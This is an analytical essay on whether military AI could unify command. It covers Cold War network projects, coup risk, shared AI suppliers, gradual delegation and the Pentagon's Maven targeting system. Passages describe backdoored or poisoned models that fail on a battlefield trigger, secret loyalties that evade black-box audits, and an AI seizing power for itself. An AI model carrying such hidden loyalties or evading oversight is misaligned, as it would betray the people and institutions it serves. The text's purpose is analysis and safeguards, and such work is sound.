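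The American comparison counts against the view that central authority produces central systems. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969 with Pentagon money. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters credits ARPANET's success to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration. ARPANET also required much less of its members than OGAS did, since a university could join without letting anyone else run its affairs.

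### The Global Information Grid and Future Combat Systems

Around 2000 the Pentagon returned to the idea of a worldwide network. The Global Information Grid was meant to give everyone, from headquarters staff to soldiers in the field, the data they needed through fibre-optic cables, new satellites with laser links, software-based radios and shared computer services. The Pentagon planned to spend tens of billions of dollars on it. Separate offices managed the parts on separate budgets and schedules, and in 2006 GAO judged this decentralised management poorly suited to the project. The Pentagon finished the fibre network, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the satellites in 2009, and the main radio for ground vehicles was cancelled in 2011. The grid never became a single system, though parts of it remain in the department's current networks.

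The Army set out to design a whole force at once, under the name Future Combat Systems, rather than connect the systems it already had. Development began in 2003 on 18 kinds of crewed vehicles, robots, drones, sensors and munitions that would share one network. Boeing and another contractor, SAIC, were in charge of making the parts work together. The vehicles were meant to be light enough to move by air. They would need less armour to survive because their crews would know where the enemy was.

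This made every part depend on the others. The light vehicles were safe only if the network worked, and the network needed new radios that a different programme was still developing. By 2006 the estimated cost had risen from about $91 billion to about $161 billion. In its report on the project that year, GAO asked for a better "business case", by which it means firm requirements, a plan to finish developing the technology, a cost estimate and proof that the Pentagon can afford the result. GAO was still citing that report in 2023, when it warned that weapons without a sound business case are more likely to run into delays, rising costs and trouble with integration. The Army had spent close to $20 billion by the time Gates cancelled the vehicles in April 2009. He cancelled them because their design did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs killed soldiers in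 lightly armoured vehicles.

### Which causes still hold

Some of these problems were due to the limits of computers at the time. Command posts no longer have to run on batch-processing computers. SAGE's software was unprecedented at about a million instructions, according to the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?*, but programs of that size are now ordinary.

Events can still overtake a large military project before it is finished. SAGE took twelve years to reach full deployment, by which time missiles mattered more than bombers, and events overtook Future Combat Systems in six. An enemy can also change the problem on purpose. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas objected that programmers would have to guess at the enemy's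 missiles and decoys, and could never test the software under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and the Navy even flew programmers to its ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Parnas's objection is strongest for a system that must work the first time and much weaker for one that staff use every day, because they can find and fix its faults before a major war. A controller for an entire armed force would handle both everyday tasks and tasks it had to get right the first time, and years of success at planning routine flights would be little evidence of how it would behave in a nuclear crisis.

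The conflict of interests between offices has changed least. WWMCCS, OGAS and the Global Information Grid all needed separate offices to spend effort or give up control for a shared system that none of them owned. AI does not remove that conflict, and may worsen it if data becomes more valuable to the office that holds it, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic analysis implies.

A list of famous failures can mislead, however, because it leaves out shared systems that worked well enough for people to stop thinking about them. For example, the Air Force built the GPS satellites, and every service navigates by them. GPS succeeded partly because it gives each user something useful without taking away any authority. This suggests that services will share systems that help them but resist any that let someone else direct their forces, which is a narrower rule than "military systems stay divided".

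### Software laid over existing systems

The best argument against relying on this history is that newer software can connect old systems without replacing them. A small program, often called a connector, copies data out of an existing database. Other software then translates the copy into a common form, so that a "vessel" in one database and a "ship" in another appear as the same kind of thing. The staff who own the original database carry on as before. If one connector breaks, the rest of the system keeps working, whereas Future Combat Systems needed vehicles, radios and software to be ready together. Maven, the main American counter-example, grew this way.

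Husain makes the related claim that adding AI to existing military equipment can produce a powerful new capability at low cost. He points to China, which reused its old J-6 and J-7 fighters as drones, and Azerbaijan, which converted Soviet-era biplanes into drones for finding and attacking air defences. These cases show that a force can find new uses for old machines without designing new ones. They are poor evidence about command networks, because converting a biplane does not require different services to agree on anything.

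Conway's law also gives this reply some support. Conway noticed that leaps in compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer, came when new groups of people entered the field. Army and Navy programme offices often do not talk to each other, but engineers at a single company can. If one company builds the connecting software for every service, that software may be as unified as the company. The company would still have to negotiate with the owner of each database, but connecting ten databases would take ten agreements with the company instead of 45 between the owners.

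The old failures are a weak guide to whether armed forces can share data and recommendations (levels 2 and 3), because trying has become so much easier. Some physical barriers remain. For example, no program on the ground can read data from a fighter whose radio cannot send it. The failures are a better guide to levels 4 and 5. A connector needs only read permission to copy the Navy's data, but to move a ship, the software would need permission to send the ship orders, which the Navy could grant for one operation and withdraw the next day.

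## The view that control could be unified without a single system

People who hold the third view worry that one controller could command many separate systems, even if no single network absorbs the others. The Navy, for example, could keep its own software, data and radio links and still lose the power to refuse an order.

Control could be unified in three ways without a single system. A small group could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only that group. A company whose product runs inside many systems, or a spy who tampered with the product, could influence all of them. Or armed forces could hand so many tasks to software, one at a time, that they could no longer manage without it.

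### A small group of people

Anyone attempting a coup needs soldiers to carry it out, or at least stand aside, and officials to run the country afterwards. Any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could remove this obstacle. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

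The power to refuse is often not written in any law or organisation chart. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Paul Scharre, gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen in 1983 showed that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report the launch to his superiors, and a program that followed the protocol would have done so. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and decided, correctly, that the alarm was false.

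The more people an unlawful order needs, the more chances there are to stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order has to pass through 20 officers, any of whom could stop it, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 12% of the time. If obedient software replaces 18 of them, the order gets through 81% of the time. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch each other. One refusal can set off many more, or everyone can go along because nobody wants to be the first to refuse.

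Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar distinguish two kinds of loyalty that an AI system might have. Loyalty here means whose interests or instructions the system puts first. A system with a singular loyalty obeys one person or small group above everyone else. This can be open, as when a president insists that military robots put his orders ahead of a court's. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its official owner but really serves someone else. For example, the head of an AI company might arrange for military robots to pass their security tests, enter service and later carry out a coup. A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until the group was strong enough to take over.

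Neither kind of loyalty requires a shared network. Ten thousand drones under fifty commanders would be very close to a unified controlling system if they would all obey one person instead of their commanders, even if no drone could exchange data with another. That person would still need a way to send the drones the order, or would have to build it in beforehand.

The argument assumes that AI can replace soldiers and officials, not just assist them, which no armed force has come close to achieving. It also assumes that the loyal machines would obey and would be stronger than any forces still under other people's control. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* warns that a coup leader would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time, so a badly aligned AI could take power for itself. This risk gives a plotter a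 selfish reason to hesitate, but it also makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

Another objection is that military services that would not agree on a common radio seem unlikely to let one leader command all their robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that competition could push armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons before adequate safeguards exist. A coup also needs fewer troops than a war, so one service's robots might be enough if the other services did not intervene.

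As safeguards, the three researchers want AI developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They argue that governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

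A robot that refused to take part in a coup would restore something like Petrov's power to say no. However, somebody has to decide what counts as a coup and train the robot to follow that rule. If a company does this alone, it gains some of the power that the rule takes from a president. Publishing the rule and asking a legislature to approve it would reduce this problem, though the legislature would still need a way to check that the robot follows it.

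### Amodei on drone fleets and surveillance

Some AI developers share this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI, with an even more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. Such a swarm might defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells AI to the US military.

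Amodei's main fear is that having too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Surveillance would make such an army more useful to a dictator. Amodei expects that a sufficiently powerful AI could break into most computers and read and make sense of the world's electronic communications. It could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so explicitly. Today's autocracies need human police and soldiers to act on such a list, some of whom will refuse to do the worst things. An autocracy with enough capable machines would not have that limit.

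He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He includes democracies because AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its forces on its own people.

Amodei considers the objection that nuclear weapons would deter a country from conquering others with drones. He replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches, though he admits that these things may not be feasible. Another objection is that other countries could build their own drones and defences. He accepts this only if they have comparably powerful AI, and fears that the leading country could use each generation of AI to build the next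 and pull further ahead.

His replies depend heavily on AI being smarter than people in most fields and running in millions of copies. He also makes an argument that doesn't assume a single winner. Several states with equally powerful AI might deter each other, but each could still repress its own population, which would have no such AI to defend itself.

Amodei would ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He finds it harder to draw a line on autonomous weapons because democracies may need them, so he asks for great caution and for oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. He also suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to privately build or stockpile military hardware.

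Amodei published the essay in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought its remedies more valuable than its warnings. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticises Amodei for treating the commercial race as inevitable when leaders like him choose to take part in it. This is a fair criticism of his motives, but it does not make a small group's control of a drone army any less dangerous.

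### A common supplier or model

Suppose an army's planning tool, an air force's tasking tool and an intelligence agency's report-writing tool all run on copies of the same language model. The tools have separate owners and sit on separate networks, but anything that training put into the model, on purpose or by accident, is in all three.

The supplier could withdraw the model or change its behaviour in an update, for example so that it ranked certain options lower. An employee or a foreign spy might plant a behaviour by altering the training data, without the supplier or the customer knowing.

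*AI Integrity* (2026) describes three kinds of tampering that subvert a model. Poisoned training data can give it a systematic political bias, such as one in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. A basic backdoor makes it misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, so an autonomous drone might work normally until it detected a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then fail to attack. The most sophisticated kind is a secret loyalty, which might need no fixed trigger because the model would work out when it could help the person or group it secretly served.

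Crude sabotage that makes a model worse at its job is relatively easy to detect because the model's test scores fall, but the drone with the backdoor would pass its tests unless the testers happened to show it the marker. *AI Integrity* says AI could plausibly become central to weapons in the near future, but it describes sabotage of such weapons as something to prepare for, though "not an immediate concern".

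Most of these forms of influence fall well short of command. A supplier can halt an operation by withdrawing its model, but it cannot order a strike. It has an outside veto, which a unified controlling system lacks. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns how far a company may restrict military use. Similarly, an enemy who stops a drone from firing does not gain control of it. To take command through a common model, someone would need that model to run in software that can issue orders, a way to direct it, and operators who did not notice or could not intervene.

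The obvious objection to this route is that the Pentagon's most secret networks are now open to eight AI suppliers, so corrupting one model would not corrupt the rest. A customer can also test a model and keep using the tested version on a network with no internet connection. The supplier would then have no live link to the model, so any hidden behaviour would have to be there on delivery or arrive in a later update.

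However, eight models behind one platform may offer less protection than eight separate systems. Whoever controls the platform can decide which data each model receives and which answers an officer sees. Replacing that platform may also be slow and expensive once a force's staff and data depend on it. But using more suppliers gives a spy more companies to try, although success at any one would gain the spy less.

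### Gradual delegation

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Some of that influence is explicit, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The rest exists because institutions need people to function. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army has a reason to look after them. If AI does most of that work, that reason weakens, even if elections still take place.

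A headquarters might go through a smaller version of the same process. At first, officers plan the day's flights themselves and compare their plan with the software's. The software's plan is usually better, so they stop making their own and check only a sample of the software's work. Training courses then drop manual planning to make room for other subjects. Finally, the force grows from 200 flights a day to 5,000, most of them flown by drones, which is more than any human staff could schedule. Officers may still reject the software's plan, but no flights would take place without it.

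The software in this example never disobeys anyone, but it does more of the work each year. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, describe a related change in commercial databases. A traditional database returns the records an officer asks for, while the newer kind uses AI agents to reason about those records. Annett and Giordano warn that this changes how people make decisions, exercise authority and remain accountable. They say armed forces should consider these effects before buying such products off the shelf.

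Gradual delegation does not necessarily produce a single controller. Fifty headquarters could each come to depend on different software, until their officers were unable to refuse its plans. That would be a serious loss of human control, but nobody would be in overall charge. Control would be unified only if the headquarters also shared a model or platform, or if one leader set the goals for all their software.

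The argument assumes that AI will become cheap and capable enough to take over most of the work, that forces which hold back from using it will fall behind, and that people will not reverse the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) disputes the last assumption. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so that in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He cites Roland's *War and Technology*, which says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could by itself provoke a major social upheaval before the AI arrives.

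The military record partly supports him. Soviet ministries resisted the national computer network, and American services have often protected their own programmes. But those organisations were resisting losing power to outsiders. An air staff that gives its planning to its own software loses no power to a rival, at least at first, so it has less reason to object. Opposition seems more likely to come from legislators, voters or soldiers who lose their jobs.

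*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic. It argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, whereas a coup may be unstoppable by the time anyone notices it. It adds that well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people, who can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Such AI could therefore increase people's effective control, and refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake.

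Time is useful only if people can still act, and officers who must choose between the software's plan and no flights at all may understand their problem without being able to fix it. But human approval does not make a decision good, and a force that ignored better advice from the software would get some people killed. The force could take the advice and still train officers to work without it, but the training would cost money every year, and its benefit might never be visible.

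### Signs of a change in control

Armed forces buy robots, standardise software and automate staff work for ordinary reasons, so none of these is a warning sign by itself. The relevant signs involve who can refuse, inspect or replace the machines.

| Route | Ordinary modernisation | Sign of a change in control |
|---|---|---|
| A small group | A service buys robots, and its usual commanders and lawyers still approve their use | One office can command the robots alone, or they obey a named person and not whoever lawfully holds the post |
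| A common supplier | Several services buy the same model, test it separately and keep a substitute ready | One supplier can change every copy at once, and no customer can inspect, delay or undo the change |
| Gradual delegation | Software drafts the plans, and staff regularly practise without it | Staff cancel the practice sessions, or can no longer finish the work during them |

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could put many American military robots under one commander without meeting any of these tests. This arrangement would be more worrying if nobody outside the command could stop its orders.

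Approval rates are harder to interpret. If officers accept 99% of the software's proposals, the software may be excellent, or the officers may have stopped checking. A headquarters could find out by adding a few proposals with deliberate errors during an exercise and counting how many they catch.

A secret loyalty might show no outward sign until someone used it. In tests for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could not look inside the models rarely detected loyalties researchers had planted, but checks of the training data reliably found the poisoned examples. An armed force that buys a finished model would therefore need access to the supplier's training records, or an independent inspector who had seen them.

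## How far the Pentagon has joined its software

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the strongest evidence that an armed force can join systems that were developed separately. On one screen, an officer can use it to find a target, choose a weapon and order a strike. Almost all the published figures about it come from the Pentagon or Palantir. They measure how many people use it and how fast it works, but not how often it is right.

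MSS grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme that the Pentagon began in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon took its place. The fullest public account of MSS is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In it, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it.

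### From a detection to a strike

A strike planned on MSS goes through six steps:

1. Data comes in from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.
2. Vision models mark what they recognise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow boxes show possible targets, and blue outlines show friendly forces and places that US forces must not strike.
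3. A person checks the label. A few clicks then turn the marked object into a proposed target.
4. Software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. A person picks one and orders the strike.
6. Drones and other sensors show the result, which the user follows on the same screen.

The ranking in step 4 uses quantities that are easy to calculate. It does not determine whether a launcher is worth one of the last long-range missiles in the region, or whether the nearest aircraft has a more important task.

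People are responsible for steps 3 and 5, so their skill matters a lot. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes an eight-hour practical course the Army was preparing for soldiers who operate the system. The official in charge of the training plan said units were getting Maven so fast that the Army needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. Eight hours may be enough to learn the interface, but learning to recognise a vision model's mistakes probably takes longer.

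### What language models add

A vision model can label a truck but not explain why it matters. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, says that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses. These models can also search thousands of detections for patterns. For example, a model might find that the same truck leaves a depot every third night, which an analyst who saw only one night's video would miss.

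Palantir's documents describe several such tools. One answers questions about documents a user uploads, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information and tools, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. The tools used Claude as their language model until Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. It includes a library of the disclosure rules that runs on a language model, and automatically sends releasable documents to partners' networks. In this small way, MSS acts as well as recommends, though it sends documents rather than orders to weapons.

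Software is also changing how units write and read reports. Defence officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to Terrill in Military Times. A person reading for eight hours a day at two minutes a page would get through 240 pages, so reading everything would take 25,000 people. Staff can check a summary against some of the original reports, but not all of them.

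The Marine Corps now uses a Maven application instead of a manual process to file situation reports, in which units tell headquarters how they are doing. This makes the reports easier for other software to read, but it does not mean a machine writes them. If language models start to write such reports, each report will need a link to the observations behind it. Otherwise a second model could treat the first model's guess as a fact from the field.

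### What the figures measure

MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Palantir claims the number has doubled every six months for more than two years, but Mazol's figures suggest it took about eight months to double.

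User counts do not measure how much each person uses the system. About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August 2026 training summit, but an officer who looked at the map once may count the same as one who planned strikes on it every day.

The figures on targeting are more striking, and each leaves out something important:

| Claim | Who made it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MSS helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war | CSIS | How many targets staff had chosen before the war |
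| Officials used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours | Defence officials, in Terrill | How many people worked on them |
| It helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley, in Harper | How many were what the software took them for |
| It can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | NGA's director, in Tom's Hardware | How many of them officers would reject |
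| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | An unnamed NGA official, in CSIS | Which steps the official timed |

Together, the first three claims show that the opening day was unusual. If US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day and 2,000 in the first four days, they struck roughly 330 a day on the other three, close to the 38-day average of about 340. One likely explanation is that staff had prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, so that day is a poor guide to how fast MSS can find new ones.

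The fourth claim suggests that finding possible targets is no longer the slow part. An average of 340 strikes a day is about 14 an hour, far below 1,000 recommendations an hour. If 20 people had to judge 1,000 recommendations in an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each one, even if they did nothing else.

Claims about speed also depend on what officials measure. Stanley told Congress that MSS and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have been timing different things, since software can move a detection to the next screen in seconds while people may still need hours to agree on who will strike what, and when.

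Supporters most often quote a comparison from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. An assessment of the 2023–24 exercises found that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people could perform as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. This is good evidence that MSS saves labour, since much of the older cell's work was moving information between systems. However, the count may leave out engineers and analysts outside the cell whose work MSS depends on. An exercise also lacks some of the confusion of a war, and the corps was not fighting an enemy that had studied MSS and was trying to fool it.

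None of these figures measures accuracy. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can sift through large datasets "often more accurately" than any analyst alone, but gave no numbers. CSIS says that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but gives no error rates. Even at a hypothetical accuracy of 98%, the system and its users would have been wrong about 260 of the 13,000 targets.

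A useful measure would compare the software's output on each target with what investigators later found there. It would include recommendations that officers rejected, civilian deaths, and the results of similar teams working without MSS. The Pentagon could publish the resulting rates without revealing where any target was.

### The Joint Fires Network and the budget

Like MSS, the Joint Fires Network matches weapons to targets. It began in 2019 as an effort to manage the many possible targets and available weapons in a war with China. An official described the problem to Breaking Defense as "who should shoot who?" If a destroyer, a bomber and a land-based missile battery all detect the same two enemy ships and have no shared plan, all three might fire at the first ship and leave the second alone.

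The Joint Fires Network started as an under-funded experiment by Indo-Pacific Command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An office led by the Air Force took it over in October 2025. Blumenstein, in *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*, says the network puts firing tasks into a common data layer so each service's software can read the same task. This is closer to shared tasking (level 4) than a common map is, although the destroyer's commanders could still refuse a task that appeared on the network.

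The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the department planned to spend more than $103 million on a budget line called Mission Command Applications in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in 2026. It asked for over $2 billion for 2027 and planned to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Some of this money is also included in the $2.3 billion.

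Officials wrote that the increase would help the capability grow from "fragmented deployments" into tools that work across all domains. The budget request is evidence that the Pentagon is prepared to spend heavily on joining its command software, and that in 2026 it did not think it had finished.

### Making Maven permanent

Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 also ordered officials to make MSS a "program of record" by the end of September. This status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including that NGA hand administration and oversight of MSS to the Pentagon's AI office and that the Army manage the contracts.

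It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 22 September Harper still described the change as due by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. In late October, Vincent (2026) wrote in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that MSS was "evolving into" the centre of the Pentagon's command plans, but did not say whether it had the new status. The memo allowed officials to adjust the timetable if a task would harm delivery of MSS to troops, so a delay would not necessarily mean the plan had failed.

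Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status prompts the services to provide training and maintenance, which Maven had lacked. But she thought Maven had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure", and worried that the new rules might squash the innovation that made it popular.

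The memo also called for a plan that would consider putting one manager in charge of CJADC2 (the Pentagon's effort to connect its forces) and moving MSS into a CJADC2 office. Leaders later suggested an Enterprise Command and Control Program Office, which would combine MSS with another data-sharing project. Such an office could avoid the divided management that hampered the Global Information Grid. But it would not own all the relevant software, because the Army is building its own Next Generation Command and Control system. The office would also manage programs and budgets rather than control ships and aircraft.

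A former senior defence official supported a single manager but warned that if Palantir made MSS the main command platform, it "would lock them in for a decade". Stanley has described MSS as Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", meaning that the Pentagon pays to use it. The Marine Corps describes it as "government-owned" but operated by a contractor. The government owns the data and the interfaces, which should make it easier to switch suppliers, but staff would still have to retrain and rebuild their procedures.

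In August 2026, DefenseScoop reported doubts about how widely the commands had the same capabilities. A Pentagon official did not directly say whether every combatant command could use the latest technology in MSS. That omission is weak evidence of failure, especially in wartime. But officials have announced how many targets they have struck, and they could also say how many commands have the current version.

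In September 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps announced that a new contract gave all Marines access to MSS (*Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). But according to Terrill, until October 2026 the licence allowed only certain commands and organisations to use it, and only on the military's secret network. From 1 October, authorised Marines in all the Corps' commands can have accounts on any network they are cleared to use. An unnamed source told Vincent that this includes unclassified, secret and top secret versions. The change widens access but does not merge the networks.

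### Allied versions

NATO has its own version of Maven. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system met all the technical requirements of NATO's operational command on 22 June. NATO has also approved the system for its classified network. It can run AI models from several companies, including Meta and the French firm Mistral, so the alliance can change models without replacing the platform.

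Poland agreed in late 2026 to pay about $300 million for five years of Maven, under the codename Saturn. Every branch of its armed forces will have access. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that, according to Poland's defence minister, the Polish military alone would hold the keys, servers and information. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that Ukraine uses Maven and other Palantir software to help intercept Russian attack drones.

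Buying the same product makes it easier for these forces to exchange data if they choose to, but it does not let an American officer give orders to a Polish unit. The risks of a common supplier remain. If Poland really controls its own keys and servers, though, it should at least be able to keep its data from other users and delay an update until its engineers have tested it.

### Plans for AI agents

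The Pentagon wants AI to carry out longer sequences of work. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced seven priority projects in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. One of them, Agent Network, is supposed to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

That phrase could describe very different agents. One might detect a launcher, request another satellite image, compare the available weapons, draft an order and wait for an officer to approve it, while another might send the order itself. The strategy does not specify which steps need a person's approval, although the term "decision support" fits the first agent better.

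Indo-Pacific Command is helping lead Agent Network. Stanley's office is also working with European Command on "Agentic Warfighting CCMD" (combatant command), an initiative that uses AI to improve decisions and automate processes. European Command had already helped turn MSS into a command-and-control tool that replaced the command's older shared map. These projects suggest that the Pentagon wants agents to work inside headquarters, on platforms that officers already use.

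The strategy requires every part of the department to list its data and explain how others can access it. Any office that denies the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. If enforced, this would help move the department towards shared data (level 2), because an office would have to explain to senior officials why it was withholding data.

In other respects the strategy works against a single system. It favours competition between small teams over central planning, and it requires software with replaceable parts, so that other companies can connect their products without the main contractor's help. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much a tool is used and how it affects missions. That rewards tools that people find useful, but also gives programme managers a reason to promote large user counts.

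Agents also need computing power that the Pentagon does not yet have. Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and called the shortage of secure computing one of its biggest challenges. Under the strategy, new AI models should be in use within 30 days of their public release. Officers might therefore get a new model just as they were learning where the old one tended to fail, and testers would have little time to find the new one's weaknesses.

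### Where Maven fits on the scale

At Central Command, MSS clearly reaches level 3 of the five-level scale. It combines many sources on one map, makes their data available to other software and recommends ways to strike. CSIS describes users ordering strikes from the same interface, so MSS also meets at least part of level 4.

Public accounts do not show how far those orders travel. An order might go directly to the crew of another service's aircraft, or it might go to that service's headquarters, where an officer could approve it and pass it on. In April 2026 the former official quoted by DefenseScoop still treated targeting directly from MSS as a future possibility. Both accounts could be right if some commands use the function and others do not.

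Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The former official also denied that AI was running the war with Iran. These statements are hard to check from outside, but no public evidence shows that MSS can order a strike without a person's approval or stop a commander from refusing one. MSS is therefore well short of level 5.

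Direct evidence that MSS had begun to order strikes by itself would be a rule that allows the software to send a strike order once certain conditions are met, or a contract that requires it to do so. Records of strike orders that no person had approved would be stronger evidence, because they would show that the software had actually sent them. An increase in users, targets or speed would not show that MSS orders strikes by itself, and neither would an agent that drafts orders for an officer to approve.

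A change in the default could be harder to spot. Officials say that nothing happens now until an officer approves. The Pentagon could reverse this so that a strike went ahead unless an officer objected within, say, 60 seconds. A spokesperson could still say that a human supervised every strike, even though a strike would go ahead if the officer was busy or asleep. Letting an officer approve 50 targets with a single click would raise a similar problem.

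Approval times would show how much officers check proposals. If officers usually took three seconds to approve a proposal that takes a minute to read, they would not meaningfully be making most of the decisions. MSS could record when each proposal appeared, when someone opened it and when someone approved it. Congress could ask for those times without learning the targets' locations.

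## What keeps military data apart

Maven can combine data only when the owners of that data give it access. A useful record may sit on another network, use a format that nobody has converted, or carry a label that bars the person who needs it from seeing it. Some of these barriers are unintended results of how the Pentagon buys equipment, and others exist to protect spies, satellites and soldiers.

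### GAO's audit of CJADC2

The fullest public study of these barriers is GAO's April 2025 audit of CJADC2, which took more than two years. The auditors read the Pentagon's plans, including classified ones, and interviewed officials from the services, the Pentagon's AI office, the team that coordinates CJADC2 and all 11 combatant commands.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon could not tell whether its spending was bringing its systems together. The Pentagon had asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) in fiscal 2025, but had no agreed way to guide how that money was spent or measure progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. GAO gave examples of separate data projects at eight of the 11 commands, and in the services and intelligence agencies.

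The plan had also become more modest. A senior Air Force official called the goal of connecting every sensor to every shooter largely unrealistic, and officials in the AI office told GAO that there would be no single data repository or integration layer for the whole department. The office had begun work on such a layer in 2023, but after a change of leadership, officials described it as a way to connect data that stays with its owners.

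Some connections did work. The AI office had run 12 experiments with live data, about one every three months. One joined two large systems so planners could see at once whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems. Central Command's planners had previously gathered that information separately and combined it in documents and slides. However, the lessons from such experiments rarely reached other parts of the department.

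GAO made three recommendations to the Secretary of Defense:

1. Set up a framework that guides spending on command and control and tracks progress.
2. Collect the lessons from experiments and operations, and share them across the department.
3. Identify, assess and address the main obstacles to CJADC2.

The Pentagon accepted two of these recommendations and partly accepted the first, arguing that its existing process for managing related programmes would be enough once it matured. In February 2026, ten months later, GAO still listed all three as open, meaning it had not confirmed a remedy, though the Pentagon may have started on one. The March 2026 memo on Maven, for instance, included a request for a plan that would cover the option of a single manager for CJADC2, which could help with the first recommendation.

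The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), an article from the military's own press, is more favourable. It describes 2025 as the year CJADC2 moved from experiments to operational development, and cites exercises with Canada, Britain and other allies. An exercise can show that two systems exchange data, but not that 11 commands are buying compatible systems.

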